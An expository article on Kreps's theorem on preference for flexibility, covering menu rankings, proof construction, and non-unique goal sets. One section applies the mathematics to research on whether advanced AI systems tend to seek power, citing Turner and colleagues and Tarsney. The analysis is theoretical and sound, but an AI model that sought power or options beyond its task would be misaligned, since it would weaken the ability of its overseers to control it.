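# Preference for flexibility: what menu-choice theorems show about power and goals

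## Ranking menus by the choices they leave open

In economics and decision theory, a preference for flexibility is a preference for having more options to choose from later, even when one already has a favourite. People who pay extra for refundable tickets show it, and so do firms that hold cash. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gave the subject its standard mathematical form. Kreps considered a person who ranks sets of options now and will later pick one option from the chosen set. He proved that if the ranking meets a few mild conditions, the person can be described as unsure of their future tastes and as valuing each set by the best pick it would allow. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theorem to sets that contain gambles as well as sure things.

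These results are unusual because they start with only a person's ranking of sets. The theorist works back from that ranking to a list of possible future tastes, without being told what the person is unsure about, or even that they are unsure.

### Booking a table before ordering a meal

In Kreps's example, someone books a table at a restaurant today but orders only on arrival, so today's decision settles which dishes they can have but not which one they will eat. An *item* is one of the things the person can eventually choose, here a dish. A *menu* is a non-empty set of items from which they will choose one later. If the only dishes in town are steak and chicken, there are three menus: {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken}.

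How a diner ranks menus depends on whether the diner chooses the dish. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) lists six ways in which someone who prefers x to y might sensibly rank {x}, {y} and {x, y}, depending on what the sets stand for. If the kitchen drew the dish at random, a diner who prefers steak would rank {steak, chicken} below {steak}, because adding chicken would only create a risk of getting it. On a menu as the term is used here, an unwanted dish does no such harm because the diner can leave it alone.

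A *complete ranking* of menus compares every pair, allows ties, and is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. There are thirteen complete rankings of three menus. Most would seem odd if a diner held them, and the question is which ones a sensible theory of later choice can produce.

### A diner who knows what they will want

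Suppose first that the diner knows exactly what they will feel like eating. A *utility function* records such a preference by giving each item a number, with higher numbers for items the person likes better. Write u(x) for the number of item x. The diner will order the best dish on offer, so the value of a menu M today is the value of that dish:

V(M) = the largest u(x) among the items x in M.

Barberà and colleagues call this the indirect-utility criterion and add that it assumes the person cares only about what they finally get, not about having had a choice.

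If menus are ranked by their best item, combining two menus A and B never produces a menu better than both. The best item of the combined menu must come from A or B, so V(A and B together) equals the larger of V(A) and V(B). In the restaurant, a diner who knows they will want steak finds {steak, chicken} exactly as good as {steak}. Only three of the thirteen rankings fit a diner who ranks menus by their best item: the two-dish menu ties with {steak} above {chicken}, it ties with {chicken} above {steak}, or all three menus tie.

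Many people would instead rank {steak, chicken} first, {steak} second and {chicken} last. They lean towards steak and would order it today, but they would still rather book a restaurant that serves both. No utility function over dishes can produce this ranking if each menu is valued only by its best dish, because the two-dish menu ranks above both single-dish menus.

The pattern also appears in experiments. Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, had subjects rank menus of work contracts and then choose how much effort to put in under the contracts they got. Forty-eight percent of the subjects strictly preferred flexibility. A model of people unsure of their later preferences explained well how choices between menus related to choices from them.

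### Valuing a menu by its expected best choice

The natural repair is to let the diner be unsure. A *goal*, in the sense needed here, is a possible later utility function over items. (Economists call it a taste, a subjective state or an ex post preference.) The diner will have one of several goals by the time the waiter comes, will know which, and will order accordingly. Today they can only weigh up the possibilities. For each goal, take the best item on the menu. Then add up the results, giving each goal a positive weight:

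V(M) = w₁ × (best u₁ in M) + w₂ × (best u₂ in M) + …, with one term for each goal.

This number is the menu's *expected best choice*. w₁, w₂ and so on are the *goal weights*, and if we interpret them as the probabilities of the goals, they form a *goal distribution*.

To apply the formula to the restaurant example, suppose the diner will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. The dish they want is worth 1 to them, and the other is worth 0.

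| | Probability | Best choice from {steak} | Best choice from {chicken} | Best choice from {steak, chicken} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner wants steak | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diner wants chicken | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the menu | | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The two-dish menu is worth 1 because the diner can get whichever dish they turn out to want. Steak alone is worth 0.9 and chicken alone 0.1, so the formula ranks the two-dish menu above both single-dish menus, which it could not do if the diner's preference were already known.

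A diner who has to order today picks the item with the highest average utility across the possible goals, which is steak, at 0.9 against 0.1 for chicken. A diner who can wait picks the best item under each goal, which gives an average of 1. Waiting never gives a lower average, and it gives a strictly higher one unless a single item is best under every goal that has positive probability. Here the difference is 0.1, so the diner should give up at most 0.1 units of utility to have chicken on the menu as well. The difference would be 0.5 if the two appetites were equally likely, and zero if steak were certain, which is the case of a known preference, where there is only one goal.

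A third dish, fish, is worth 0.6 to the diner under either goal. As the only dish on the menu, it is far better than chicken, which is worth 0.1. Adding fish to {steak} raises the menu's value from 0.9 to 0.96, because a diner who wants chicken would rather have fish than steak. Adding it to {steak, chicken} doesn't raise the value, because the diner wouldn't order it under either goal. An item that is a good choice on its own can therefore add nothing to a menu, depending on what else is on it.

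The formula allows six of the thirteen possible rankings. Three are those that a known preference allows, and the other three put the two-dish menu strictly on top. The remaining seven put the two-dish menu strictly below one of the single dishes. No goals with positive weights can produce them, because adding a dish to a menu never makes the best available dish worse. These seven rankings reflect a wish for commitment rather than for open options. For example, a diner on a diet may prefer a restaurant where the tempting dish is off the menu. Dekel and colleagues drop the assumption that flexibility never hurts for most of their analysis, partly to make room for temptation.

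The word "goal" covers more than appetite here. Barberà and colleagues point out that someone might prefer {x, y} to {x} because x may no longer be available later. The formula can represent this case by treating "the steak has run out" as another goal, under which ordering steak is worth no more than going hungry. We therefore can't tell from a ranking of menus alone whether a diner's appetite might change or the diner doubts that the kitchen will have the dish. Barberà and colleagues also mention people who value freedom of choice for its own sake, and who might rank the three menus in the same order even with no uncertainty.

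### From a formula to a theorem

A *representation theorem* identifies which rankings a given formula can fit, which is harder than writing down a formula that fits one diner. The theorem starts from axioms, which are conditions on the ranking itself and don't mention utilities or goals. It establishes that a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if some version of the formula reproduces it, meaning that the formula gives one menu a higher number than another exactly when the ranking puts it higher.

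The simplest example concerns single items. A person's ranking of a finite set of dishes is complete and transitive if and only if some utility function reproduces it. Any ranking that a utility function reproduces is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Conversely, a utility function can be constructed from any complete and transitive ranking by assigning each dish the number of dishes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. A better dish gets a higher number because it is at least as good as everything the worse dish is at least as good as, and also as itself. Tied dishes get the same number.

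In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices among bets are those of someone who assigns probabilities to events and maximises expected utility. Kreps did the same for menus, constructing goals from a person's choices. As Dekel and colleagues note, Savage found probabilities in preferences over bets, while Kreps found a person's view of their possible future selves in their preferences for flexibility. However, Savage gave the person a list of possible states of the world at the outset, which Kreps did not give his diner.

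Both results are "as if" claims. A person whose ranking meets Savage's conditions behaves as if they had probabilities, and economists seldom worry about whether the probabilities are really in the person's head. Dekel and colleagues admit that the question is more delicate for menus. They wanted to model people who cannot foresee everything that might happen, yet in their representation those people have a coherent view of every way they might come to feel about the outcomes. They say they remain agnostic about whether a person does foresee all their possible future tastes or the description is only a convenient one for an observer.

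### Flexibility before Kreps

Economists had connected flexibility with uncertainty long before the first theorems about menus. Hart (1937) argued in *Anticipations, Business Planning, and the Cycle* that firms uncertain about the future make more flexible plans, and that uncertainty about capital markets leads them to hold liquid assets. In Hart's account, the firm is uncertain about business conditions but knows what it wants.

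Tjalling Koopmans shifted the uncertainty to the decision-maker's own future preferences. At a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a planner who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might build machinery that can serve many kinds of production, although more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the future pattern of output were already settled. Koopmans was interested in a preference ordering that allowed for its own revision. He had explored the idea in a discussion paper, *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), which appeared in print in 1964, but by his own account his speculations had not gone very far. He thought the idea would be hard to formalise but worth the effort.

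In the 1970s Steven Goldman applied random preferences to money. A person who does not know what they will want to buy has a reason to hold cash, which leaves their choices open, alongside an asset that pays more but limits those choices. Fraser (1980), in *On Raddom Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets (Revised)*, extended Goldman's model to two assets besides money and found that people always hold some of the highest-yielding and least flexible asset along with cash.

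In all this work except Koopmans's sketch, the economist assumes uncertainty and derives the value of flexibility from it. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy 1984) still follows that order, and ties the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. Kreps reversed the order, starting with the ranking of menus and deriving the uncertainty about future tastes from it.

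### Positions, power and the goals behind them

The same mathematics applies if the items on a menu are outcomes instead of dishes. A *position* is then a situation an agent can be in, described by the menu of outcomes the agent can bring about from there. Someone with savings and a passport has a longer menu than someone in a locked cell. It is natural to say that the first person has more power, meaning that they could achieve a wide range of goals, whatever their goals happen to be.

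Researchers who study whether advanced AI systems would tend to seek power have tried to make this notion precise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its measure of a position's power on the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over a probability distribution of goals. Apart from some adjustments for time, this is the expected best choice with outcomes in place of dishes. The distribution is an explicit part of the measure and greatly affects the result. If it assigns all the probability to the single goal of being in a certain dead end, that dead end has maximal power under this measure.

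Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to an agent's goals. He describes a position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about from it, and equates more power with a larger set. The comparison is easy when one set contains the other, as the traveller's contains the prisoner's if the traveller could always choose to sit in a cell. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A year at sea and a year in parliament each make things possible that the other rules out, so containment can't rank them.

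Suppose someone fills the gaps by ranking every position against every other by how much power it gives, and insists that they have taken no view on what anyone wants. Their ranking of positions is also a ranking of menus, so if there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking meets Kreps's conditions, his theorem applies to it as it does to the diner's, and some collection of weighted goals will reproduce it exactly. Does ranking positions by power therefore commit a person to a distribution over goals, whether or not they had one in mind? If it does, no one can call one position more powerful than another in general without some hidden opinion about which goals count and how much, and an argument about who has more power may really be about which goals count.

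## Kreps's theorem and how its proof builds the goals

Kreps's theorem gives a test for whether any set of goals fits a ranking of menus, and his proof constructs such a set for every ranking that passes. The construction matters as much as the test for someone who ranks positions by power and denies having any goals in mind, because it shows what the goals are made from.

### The theorem

Start with a finite set of items and a ranking of all the menus they allow. Kreps imposes two axioms besides completeness and transitivity. *Monotonicity* is the preference for flexibility itself: a menu is at least as good as any of its subsets. *Kreps's second axiom* is about additions that gain nothing. If adding the items of B to a menu A leaves the diner indifferent, then adding them to a larger menu that contains A must leave the diner indifferent too. With ∪ for combining menus and ~ for a tie:

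if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

Theorem 1 states that a ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies both axioms if and only if there are finitely many goals u₁, …, uₙ such that the sum

v(A) = (best u₁ in A) + … + (best uₙ in A)

reproduces the ranking.

This sum is the expected best choice with each goal's weight multiplied into its utilities. A goal with weight 3 has the same effect as a goal with weight 1 and utilities three times as large. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, note that one can read the sum either as a way of aggregating the goals or as an expectation in which all the goals are equally likely.

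If a diner knows what they will want, then whenever A is at least as good as B, A is also as good as A ∪ B. Kreps called this condition strategic rationality. It is much stronger than the second axiom, which allows A ∪ B to be better than both A and B and restricts preferences only when adding B to A brings no improvement.

### Why every set of goals obeys the axioms

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If a ranking comes from such a sum, monotonicity holds because adding a dish to a menu never lowers the best available utility under any goal.

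For the second axiom, suppose that adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged. Adding options can't lower any term in the sum, so every term must be unchanged. Under every goal, then, A already had an option at least as good as everything in B. That remains true when C is also on the menu, so B still adds nothing. For example, fish added nothing to {steak, chicken}, so it also adds nothing to {steak, chicken, soup}.

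Dekel and colleagues draw the same inference about the diner's beliefs. A person who is indifferent to having one more option must think that it would not beat everything already on the menu in any future state. They then have no reason to change their mind when the menu grows. The axiom excludes people for whom two items are each useless alone but valuable together, and it is fair to ask whether it should do so when the ranking is of positions by power.

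The axiom is also called *ordinal submodularity*, after a property of numerical values. A value v is submodular if the amount that B adds to a menu never grows as the menu gets larger. The expected value of the best choice is submodular because, under each goal, the better a menu already is, the less B can improve it. A bare ranking contains no amounts, so the axiom requires only that if B adds nothing to a menu, it also adds nothing to a larger one. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) compares several such conditions. For rankings that are transitive and monotonic, Kreps's condition is equivalent to a weakened form of one that Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon introduced in 1994 to study how optimal choices shift when circumstances change.

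Kreps's axiom requires only that useless additions to a menu stay useless as the menu grows. If flexibility also never hurts, his theorem implies that the menus can be assigned numbers, in order of preference, so that all additions have diminishing returns.

### Which goals a ranking permits

The harder half of the proof constructs goals from a ranking that satisfies the axioms. It uses only very simple goals, each of which divides the items into those the diner likes and those they don't. If S is the set of disliked items, the goal is "get something outside S". A menu meets this goal unless every item on it is in S.

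The proof looks for all the sets S whose goals do not contradict a tie. Suppose {steak} ties with {steak, soup}. A goal that dislikes steak and likes soup then cannot have positive weight, because it would make adding soup worthwhile. So if S contains steak, it must also contain soup.

A menu A *dominates* a menu B if adding B to A gains nothing, that is, if A ~ A ∪ B. A then also dominates each single item of B, because by monotonicity adding one item gains no more than adding them all. Let f(A) be the set of all items that A dominates, including A's own items. A menu S is *closed* if f(S) = S, meaning that adding any item outside S would improve it.

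Four facts about f carry the proof.

- A ties with f(A). To see this, add the dominated items to A one at a time. The first gains nothing by definition. The second would have gained nothing if added to A alone, so by the second axiom it gains nothing now that the first is there, and so on until they are all in. This makes f(A) the largest menu that A dominates.
- If A lies inside a closed menu S, so does f(A). An item that gains nothing when added to A also gains nothing when added to S, by the second axiom again, and a closed menu already contains every such item.
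- f(A) is itself closed. If adding some item z to f(A) gained nothing, then A, f(A) and f(A) ∪ {z} would all tie. By monotonicity A ∪ {z} would tie with them, so z would already be in f(A).
- If one closed menu lies strictly inside another, the larger is strictly better. Otherwise the smaller would dominate the larger and, being closed, would have to contain it.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, restate the construction in modern terms. Under Kreps's axioms f is a *closure operator*, a notion from topology, and the same mathematics describes how a program sorts data. There, f(A) is the smallest class that contains all the examples in A, and the two-valued goals correspond to yes-or-no labels such as "horse". They also show that a single goal, which represents a known preference, generates f exactly when, of any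 two closed menus, one contains the other.

### Choosing the numbers

Each closed menu S supplies one goal. Give that goal utility 0 for the items outside S and a negative number a(S) for the items inside it. The best item in a menu A is then worth 0 if A has anything outside S, and a(S) if A lies wholly inside S. Adding up over all the goals gives

v(A) = the sum of a(S) over the closed menus S that contain A.

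A and f(A) lie inside exactly the same closed menus, so they get the same value, as required because they tie in the ranking. The proof therefore only has to put the closed menus in the right order.

The numbers come from an induction that runs down the ranking. At the top is the menu of all the items, which is the only closed menu at its level, and any negative number will do for it. Suppose every closed menu above some level already has its number, and consider the closed menus that tie at the next level down. If S is one of them, the closed menus that strictly contain S all rank above it, so their numbers are fixed. Call their sum b(S). Then

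v(S) = b(S) + a(S),

and only a(S) is still free. Choose a target value t that is lower than the value of the level above and lower than b(S) for every closed menu S at this level. Setting a(S) = t − b(S) gives all of these menus the same value t, and each a(S) is negative because t is below b(S). With finitely many items there are finitely many levels, so the process reaches the bottom.

### The count ranking

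Suppose the possible dishes are steak, chicken and fish, and a diner ranks one menu above another exactly when it has more dishes. Under this *count ranking*, adding a missing dish always improves a menu, so all seven menus are closed.

Setting every a(S) to −1 is enough. The menu {steak} lies inside four closed menus: itself, {steak, chicken}, {steak, fish} and the full menu. Its value is therefore −4, and the other single-dish menus have the same value. Each pair lies inside two closed menus, itself and the full menu, so its value is −2. The full menu lies only inside itself, so its value is −1. Adding dishes always raises a menu's value, as the ranking requires.

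These numbers correspond to probabilities. If the diner tosses a coin for each dish to settle whether they like it, there are eight possible results. In seven of them, the disliked dishes form one of the seven menus. In the eighth, the diner likes everything, so that result doesn't affect how the menus compare. The chance that the diner dislikes everything on the menu is 4/8 for one dish, 2/8 for two and 1/8 for three. These are the values above divided by eight, with the sign changed. So a person who only counts dishes ranks menus as if each dish had an independent, even chance of being liked.

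The same holds for someone who ranks positions by how many outcomes an agent can bring about from them. Even if they have never thought about what the agent wants, they rank positions the same way as someone who thinks each outcome has an independent 50% chance of being wanted.

### A diner with two appetites

The count ranking is unusually symmetrical. The diner from the previous section has a 0.9 chance of wanting steak and a 0.1 chance of wanting chicken, with fish as a fallback. That diner's ranking is a better test because we know the goals behind it.

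The formula ranks the seven menus strictly, except that {steak, chicken} ties with the full menu. So every menu except {steak, chicken} is closed. If we work down from the top and choose the next whole number that meets the requirements, we get the following.

| Closed menu S | Goal: get something outside S | Sum from larger closed menus, b(S) | a(S) | v(S) | Value in the diner's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
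| steak, chicken, fish | impossible | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| steak, fish | chicken | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.96 |
| steak | chicken or fish | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0.9 |
| chicken, fish | steak | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0.64 |
| fish | steak or chicken | −5 | −1 | −6 | 0.6 |
| chicken | steak or fish | −4 | −3 | −7 | 0.1 |

The values in the fifth column rank the menus in the same order as the diner does. {steak, chicken} lies inside only the full menu, so it gets −1 and ties with the full menu.

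But the proof changes the goals. The diner had two possible appetites, and fish was a decent second best under both. The proof replaces them with five appetites (and one that no menu can satisfy), each dividing the dishes into welcome and unwelcome ones. In one of them the diner wants chicken or fish and is unhappy with steak, although the original diner preferred fish to steak only when chicken was the favorite. The proof recovers the ranking but is not meant to recover the state of mind that produced it. Many other sets of goals would also fit the ranking.

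### Adding up is only one way to combine the goals

Kreps also considered a more general formula, which combines the best achievable utilities under each goal into one value for the menu. The rule for combining them, called the *aggregator*, can be any rule whose value rises whenever one of those utilities rises and none falls. For example, it can be a sum, or a product if the utilities are all positive.

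The looser formula fits exactly the same rankings as the sum, because the argument that goals obey the axioms doesn't depend on addition. If adding B to A leaves the value unchanged, then no goal's best result has risen, since any rise would have increased the value. So B adds nothing to A under any goal, and it still adds nothing when C joins the menu. Any ranking that comes from a strictly increasing aggregator therefore satisfies the two axioms, and by Theorem 1 some sum reproduces it.

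Dekel and colleagues give an example that can be put in terms of dishes. A diner has three possible appetites, one each for steak, chicken and fish. Under each appetite, the wanted dish is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. A menu's value is the worth of its best dish under the steak appetite times the worth of its best dish under the chicken appetite, plus the worth of its best dish under the fish appetite. Each menu with a single dish has a value of 3.

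No sum over these three appetites gives the same ranking as the multiplying rule. The single dishes tie, so in a sum, getting the wanted dish would have to matter equally under each appetite, and then all three pairs would tie. But under the multiplying rule, {steak, chicken} is worth 5 and the other two pairs are worth 4.

A sum does work with different goals. Dekel and colleagues use three goals. Steak, chicken and fish are worth 3, 0 and 1 under the first, 0, 3 and 1 under the second, and 4, 4 and 5 under the third.

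| Menu | Multiplying rule, original goals | Sum, new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Any single dish | 3 | 7 |
| {steak, fish} or {chicken, fish} | 4 | 9 |
| {steak, chicken} | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 11 |

Dekel and colleagues conclude that additivity places no restriction on a ranking in Kreps's setting. A ranking of menus is therefore no evidence that a person adds up their goals. Interpreting the weights as probabilities depends on the sum, so the ranking alone doesn't support that interpretation.

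The looser formula can also use fewer goals than there are closed menus. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to find the minimum. They first remove every closed menu that is the overlap of other closed menus. The minimum is the size of the largest collection of remaining menus in which none contains another. For the diner with two appetites, {fish} is removed because it is the overlap of {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish}, and the minimum is two, the number the diner started with. For the count ranking of three dishes, the minimum is three.

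### What the axioms contribute

The proof can construct goals for a person who only counts options, and in a sense it could do so for anybody. Even without the two axioms, we can treat every menu as if it were closed and assign the menus any numbers v that respect the ranking. Working down from the full menu to the single items, we can always solve for the a(S) that add up to those values. The only possible problem is that some of the a(S) may be positive.

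The diner on a diet shows what a positive number means. Suppose {salad} is worth 2 to this diner, {salad, cake} is worth 1 and {cake} is worth 0. The full menu's number is then 1. The number for {cake} must be −1, which gives an ordinary goal of eating something other than cake. The number for {salad} must be +1. A menu gets that 1 only if it contains nothing except salad, so adding cake removes it. As a goal, this is a craving for cake with a negative weight. When the diner chooses a restaurant, being able to satisfy the craving later lowers the menu's value.

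Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proved more generally that with finitely many items, a sum of this kind exists even without Kreps's two substantive axioms. Möbius inversion recovers numbers attached to sets from the totals they add up to, and Nehring (1999) used a variant of it to give a simpler proof of Kreps's theorem.

So the existence of some sum over goals shows only that a person's ranking is complete and transitive. The two axioms guarantee that every weight can be positive, which means the person ranks menus as if they welcomed every chance to satisfy a possible future goal. Any theorem that reveals hidden goals in a ranking of positions by power must therefore rely on the weights being positive.

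### Infinitely many items

The proof needs finiteness in two places, when it adds dominated items one at a time and when it works down the levels of the ranking.

Let the items be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose all finite menus tie, all infinite menus tie, and every infinite menu is better than every finite one. This ranking is complete, transitive and monotonic. It also satisfies the second axiom. If an addition to a menu gains nothing, either the menu was already infinite or both the menu and the addition are finite. In either case, making the same addition to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't change whether the larger menu is infinite, so it gains nothing there either.

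Yet no goals fit this ranking. The menu {1} ties with {1, 2}, so every goal must rank 1 at least as high as 2. It also ties with every other pair that includes 1, so every goal must rank 1 at least as high as every other number. That would make {1} as good as the menu of all the numbers, but the ranking puts {1} strictly lower. Adding any single number to {1} doesn't improve the menu, but adding infinitely many does. Goals that value a menu only by its best item can't explain that, so even the looser formula fails.

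In other cases goals exist but the sum breaks down. One example extends the count ranking to the whole numbers by ranking all infinite menus equally, above every finite menu. The closed menus are then the finite ones and the menu of all the numbers. Kreps's induction cannot continue past the menu of all the numbers, because there is no largest finite menu to take next.

No other choice of the a(S) would help. The number for the full menu shifts every value equally, so we can ignore it and treat infinite menus as worth 0. The value of {1} is the sum of a(S) over all finite menus that contain 1, which must be finite. The value of {1, m} is the part of that sum from menus that also contain m. Each finite menu contains only finitely many numbers, so this part shrinks towards 0 as m grows. Since all pairs tie, they must all be worth exactly 0, the same as an infinite menu, but every pair is supposed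 to be strictly worse than an infinite menu.

We can still represent the ranking by tossing a fair coin independently for each number to decide whether it is welcome. A menu of n numbers then contains a welcome one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and an infinite menu contains one with probability 1. This uses uncountably many goals, one for each infinite sequence of tosses, and each has probability zero. An average over goals therefore replaces the sum, and no single goal affects it.

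Kreps extended the looser formula to infinitely many items but left a gap, which he pointed out. If the goals are continuous, so that similar items have similar utilities, then the ranking of menus is continuous too. He thought the converse seemed reasonable but could not prove it, because the utility functions his proof constructed might jump. The gap matters because a utility function with jumps may have no highest value on a menu, which would leave the person no best item to pick later. Evren (2020), in *Preference for Flexibility*, closed the gap for items that form a compact metric space, such as the quantities from 0 to 1. In that setting, a continuous ranking cannot jump upward between an infinite menu and the finite menus that approximate it, which excludes examples like the two-level ranking.

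### Kreps's own reading

Kreps called his approach descriptive. The goals summarise how a person ranks menus, and the person need not accept the summary as an account of their reasons. This modest claim fits the proof, which uses only the list of ties and strict preferences. The goal "get something outside S" restates one entry on that list, that adding any item from outside S would improve S.

In 1992 Kreps gave the theorem a more psychological interpretation. Dekel and colleagues quote him asking what behaviour would show that a person expects events they cannot foresee. He proposed looking at how much flexibility the person wants to keep. Someone who thought they had listed everything that could happen would be willing to fix their response to each possibility today, while someone who suspects the list is incomplete would rather leave some choices open. On this interpretation, the goals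 represent whatever is missing from the list.

Neither interpretation is part of the theorem. A person who ranks positions by counting outcomes can truthfully say they never had the coin-toss goals in mind. But as long as there are finitely many outcomes, some set of goals would produce their ranking.

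## How one ranking can fit many different sets of goals

Kreps's theorem guarantees that any ranking that obeys his axioms fits at least one set of goals. Usually a great many sets fit, and two of them may have no goal in common. So we may be able to show that someone ranks positions by power as if they had goals in mind, without being able to say what those goals are.

The count ranking shows how much the sets of goals that fit one ranking can vary. It is also a natural ranking for someone whose only view is that more options are better. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) proves that, among all complete rankings of menus, the count ranking leads to choices closest overall to those based only on the rule that a menu is at least as good as its subsets.

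### Four sets of goals for a person who counts dishes

An independent coin toss for each dish gives one set of goals that fits the count ranking of steak, chicken and fish. Dekel and colleagues give two more.

One set, the *plain goals*, consists of the three appetites from the example of the multiplying rule, with the favourite dish worth 2 and the others worth 1 each. In the other set, the *graded goals*, the diner also has a second choice under each appetite. Steak, chicken and fish are worth 2, 0 and 1 under the first appetite, 1, 2 and 0 under the second, and 0, 1 and 2 under the third.

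With the plain goals, {steak} is worth 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. With the graded goals, it is worth 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. In both sets, the other single dishes are worth the same as steak, every pair is worth 5, and the full menu is worth 6. Both sets therefore rank menus by the number of dishes, but they have no goal in common, because every plain goal has a tie for second place and no graded goal has any ties. A person who ranks menus by counting dishes might never care which dish they get when they miss their favourite, or might always care.

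A fourth set comes from a method in Nehring and Puppe (1999), *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, which builds on an observation by Kreps. Kreps's proof produces one yes-or-no goal for each closed menu (a menu that any further item would improve). The method combines the goals from closed menus that nest inside one another. For example, {steak} lies inside {steak, chicken}, and both are closed. They supply the goals "get something other than steak" and "get something other than steak or chicken". Fish meets both goals, chicken meets only the first and steak meets neither, so together they amount to a single goal that ranks fish first, chicken second and steak last. Repeating this for every such chain of menus gives all six strict orders of the three dishes. If a diner's first choice is worth 2, the second 1 and the third 0, adding up the value of each menu's best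 dish over the six orders again gives the count ranking.

| Goals | Any one dish | Any two dishes | All three dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Graded | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| All six strict orders | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| A coin toss for each dish (chance that the menu has a liked dish) | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |

A set that combines the three plain goals with the three graded ones also fits the ranking. A diner who might have any of these six goals values menus of one, two and three dishes at 7, 10 and 12. This diner has twice as many possible goals as one with only the plain goals, but ranks every menu the same way. So counting the goals in a set that fits a person's ranking doesn't tell us how unsure they are about what they will want.

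### Which sets of goals fit

Theorem 2 in Kreps's paper characterises which changes to a set of goals leave the ranking unchanged. Dekel and colleagues remark that there seems to be no simple or useful way to describe these changes.

There is a simple test, however, if the aggregator can be any strictly increasing function, not just a sum. A set of goals fits the ranking if adding items to a menu raises its rank exactly when, under at least one goal, one of the new items is better than everything already on the menu.

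Any set of goals that fits must pass, because a strictly increasing aggregator rises when some goal's best result rises and stays the same when none does. Passing is also enough. Suppose menu A does at least as well as menu B under every goal. Adding B to A then gains nothing, so A ties with the combined menu, which by monotonicity is at least as good as B. If A also does strictly better under some goal, adding A to B raises that goal's best result, so the combined menu ranks strictly above B, and so does A. The ranking therefore never conflicts with the goals, and numbering the menus in order of preference gives a strictly increasing aggregator.

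Under the count ranking, adding any dish improves the menu, even when it is the only one missing. Each dish must therefore be the sole favourite under some goal. This condition is also sufficient, so the diner's second and third choices make no difference. With three goals, one for each favourite, the remaining two dishes can be ranked in three ways under each goal (either one ahead, or a tie). This gives 27 different sets of three goals, all of which fit the count ranking with some aggregator.

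Only three of the 27 sets of goals can produce the count ranking by addition: the plain goals, the graded goals, and the graded goals with second and third place swapped. In that ranking, all pairs of dishes tie, so getting the favourite instead of the second choice must matter equally under every goal. Single dishes also tie, so no dish can gain more than another from being a good second choice. With three goals, that happens only if there are no second choices, or if each dish is second exactly once and those second places matter equally.

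If we knew people's goals, we could use this to test whether they add them up. But we have only the ranking, and as the multiplying rule showed, an observer who rejects addition for one set of goals can switch to another set for which addition does fit the ranking.

The sign of a goal's weight can be just as uncertain. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who sometimes prefer commitment, and they construct a ranking that fits two different sums. One goal has a weight of 2 in one sum and −1 in the other. Someone who knew only the ranking couldn't tell whether the person looked forward to satisfying that goal or wanted to avoid it as a temptation.

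### What the fitting sets have in common

A ranking does settle some things about the goals. If {x} ties with {x, y}, then x must be at least as good as y under every goal in every set that fits. Nehring and Puppe call such preferences rigid. The count ranking has no rigid preferences between different dishes, because adding a second dish always improves a one-dish menu, and this is why the sets of goals that fit it can differ so much.

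Strict preferences are less reliable. Consider a restaurant that serves steak, chicken and a mixed grill with some of each. The diner will want either steak or chicken, and the mixed grill is as good as whichever one they want. This diner ranks {mixed grill} strictly above {steak}. When they want steak, though, they like the two equally, so the strict ranking doesn't imply that they would always rather have the mixed grill.

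This is true of every set of goals that fits the ranking. Adding the mixed grill to {steak, chicken} gains nothing, so under every goal either steak or chicken is at least as good as the grill. Adding steak to {chicken} does help, so some goal ranks steak above chicken, and under that goal steak must be at least as good as the grill. The example is Nehring and Puppe's, with dishes in place of their letters. A strict preference between two single items can come from some goals while the others rate the items equally.

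We also can't narrow the possibilities by assuming that people always have a strict preference when they choose. Suppose that every two-dish menu ties with the full menu and beats every single dish. If some goal had a sole favourite, removing that dish from the full menu would make the diner worse off under that goal, so the full menu would beat the remaining pair. Every goal that affects this ranking must therefore have a tie for first place. For example, the diner might turn out to be happy with anything except steak, anything except chicken, or anything except fish. The count ranking, by contrast, fits goals with or without ties.

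### Why the choice of goals matters

If we only want to predict which menu someone will choose, it makes no difference which fitting set we use. The choice of set matters when we treat the goals as that person's view of the future. Dekel and colleagues compare the situation with Savage's theorem, where a person's bets determine a single set of probabilities. Much of the appeal of saying that people behave as if they had probabilities comes from knowing which probabilities they are. Kreps's theorem doesn't determine a single set of goals, so we can't assign the goals probabilities, and with several people we can't say what they commonly believe about one another's goals.

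Uniqueness isn't always necessary. Economists can measure a person's risk aversion even though the person's utility function has no fixed unit or zero point, because the measure is the same for every permissible version of the function. Dekel and colleagues raise this possibility for goals too, but without a useful description of the permissible changes, it is hard to know which measures would stay the same. Their solution is to add lotteries to the menus and restrict the goals to those that obey expected utility.

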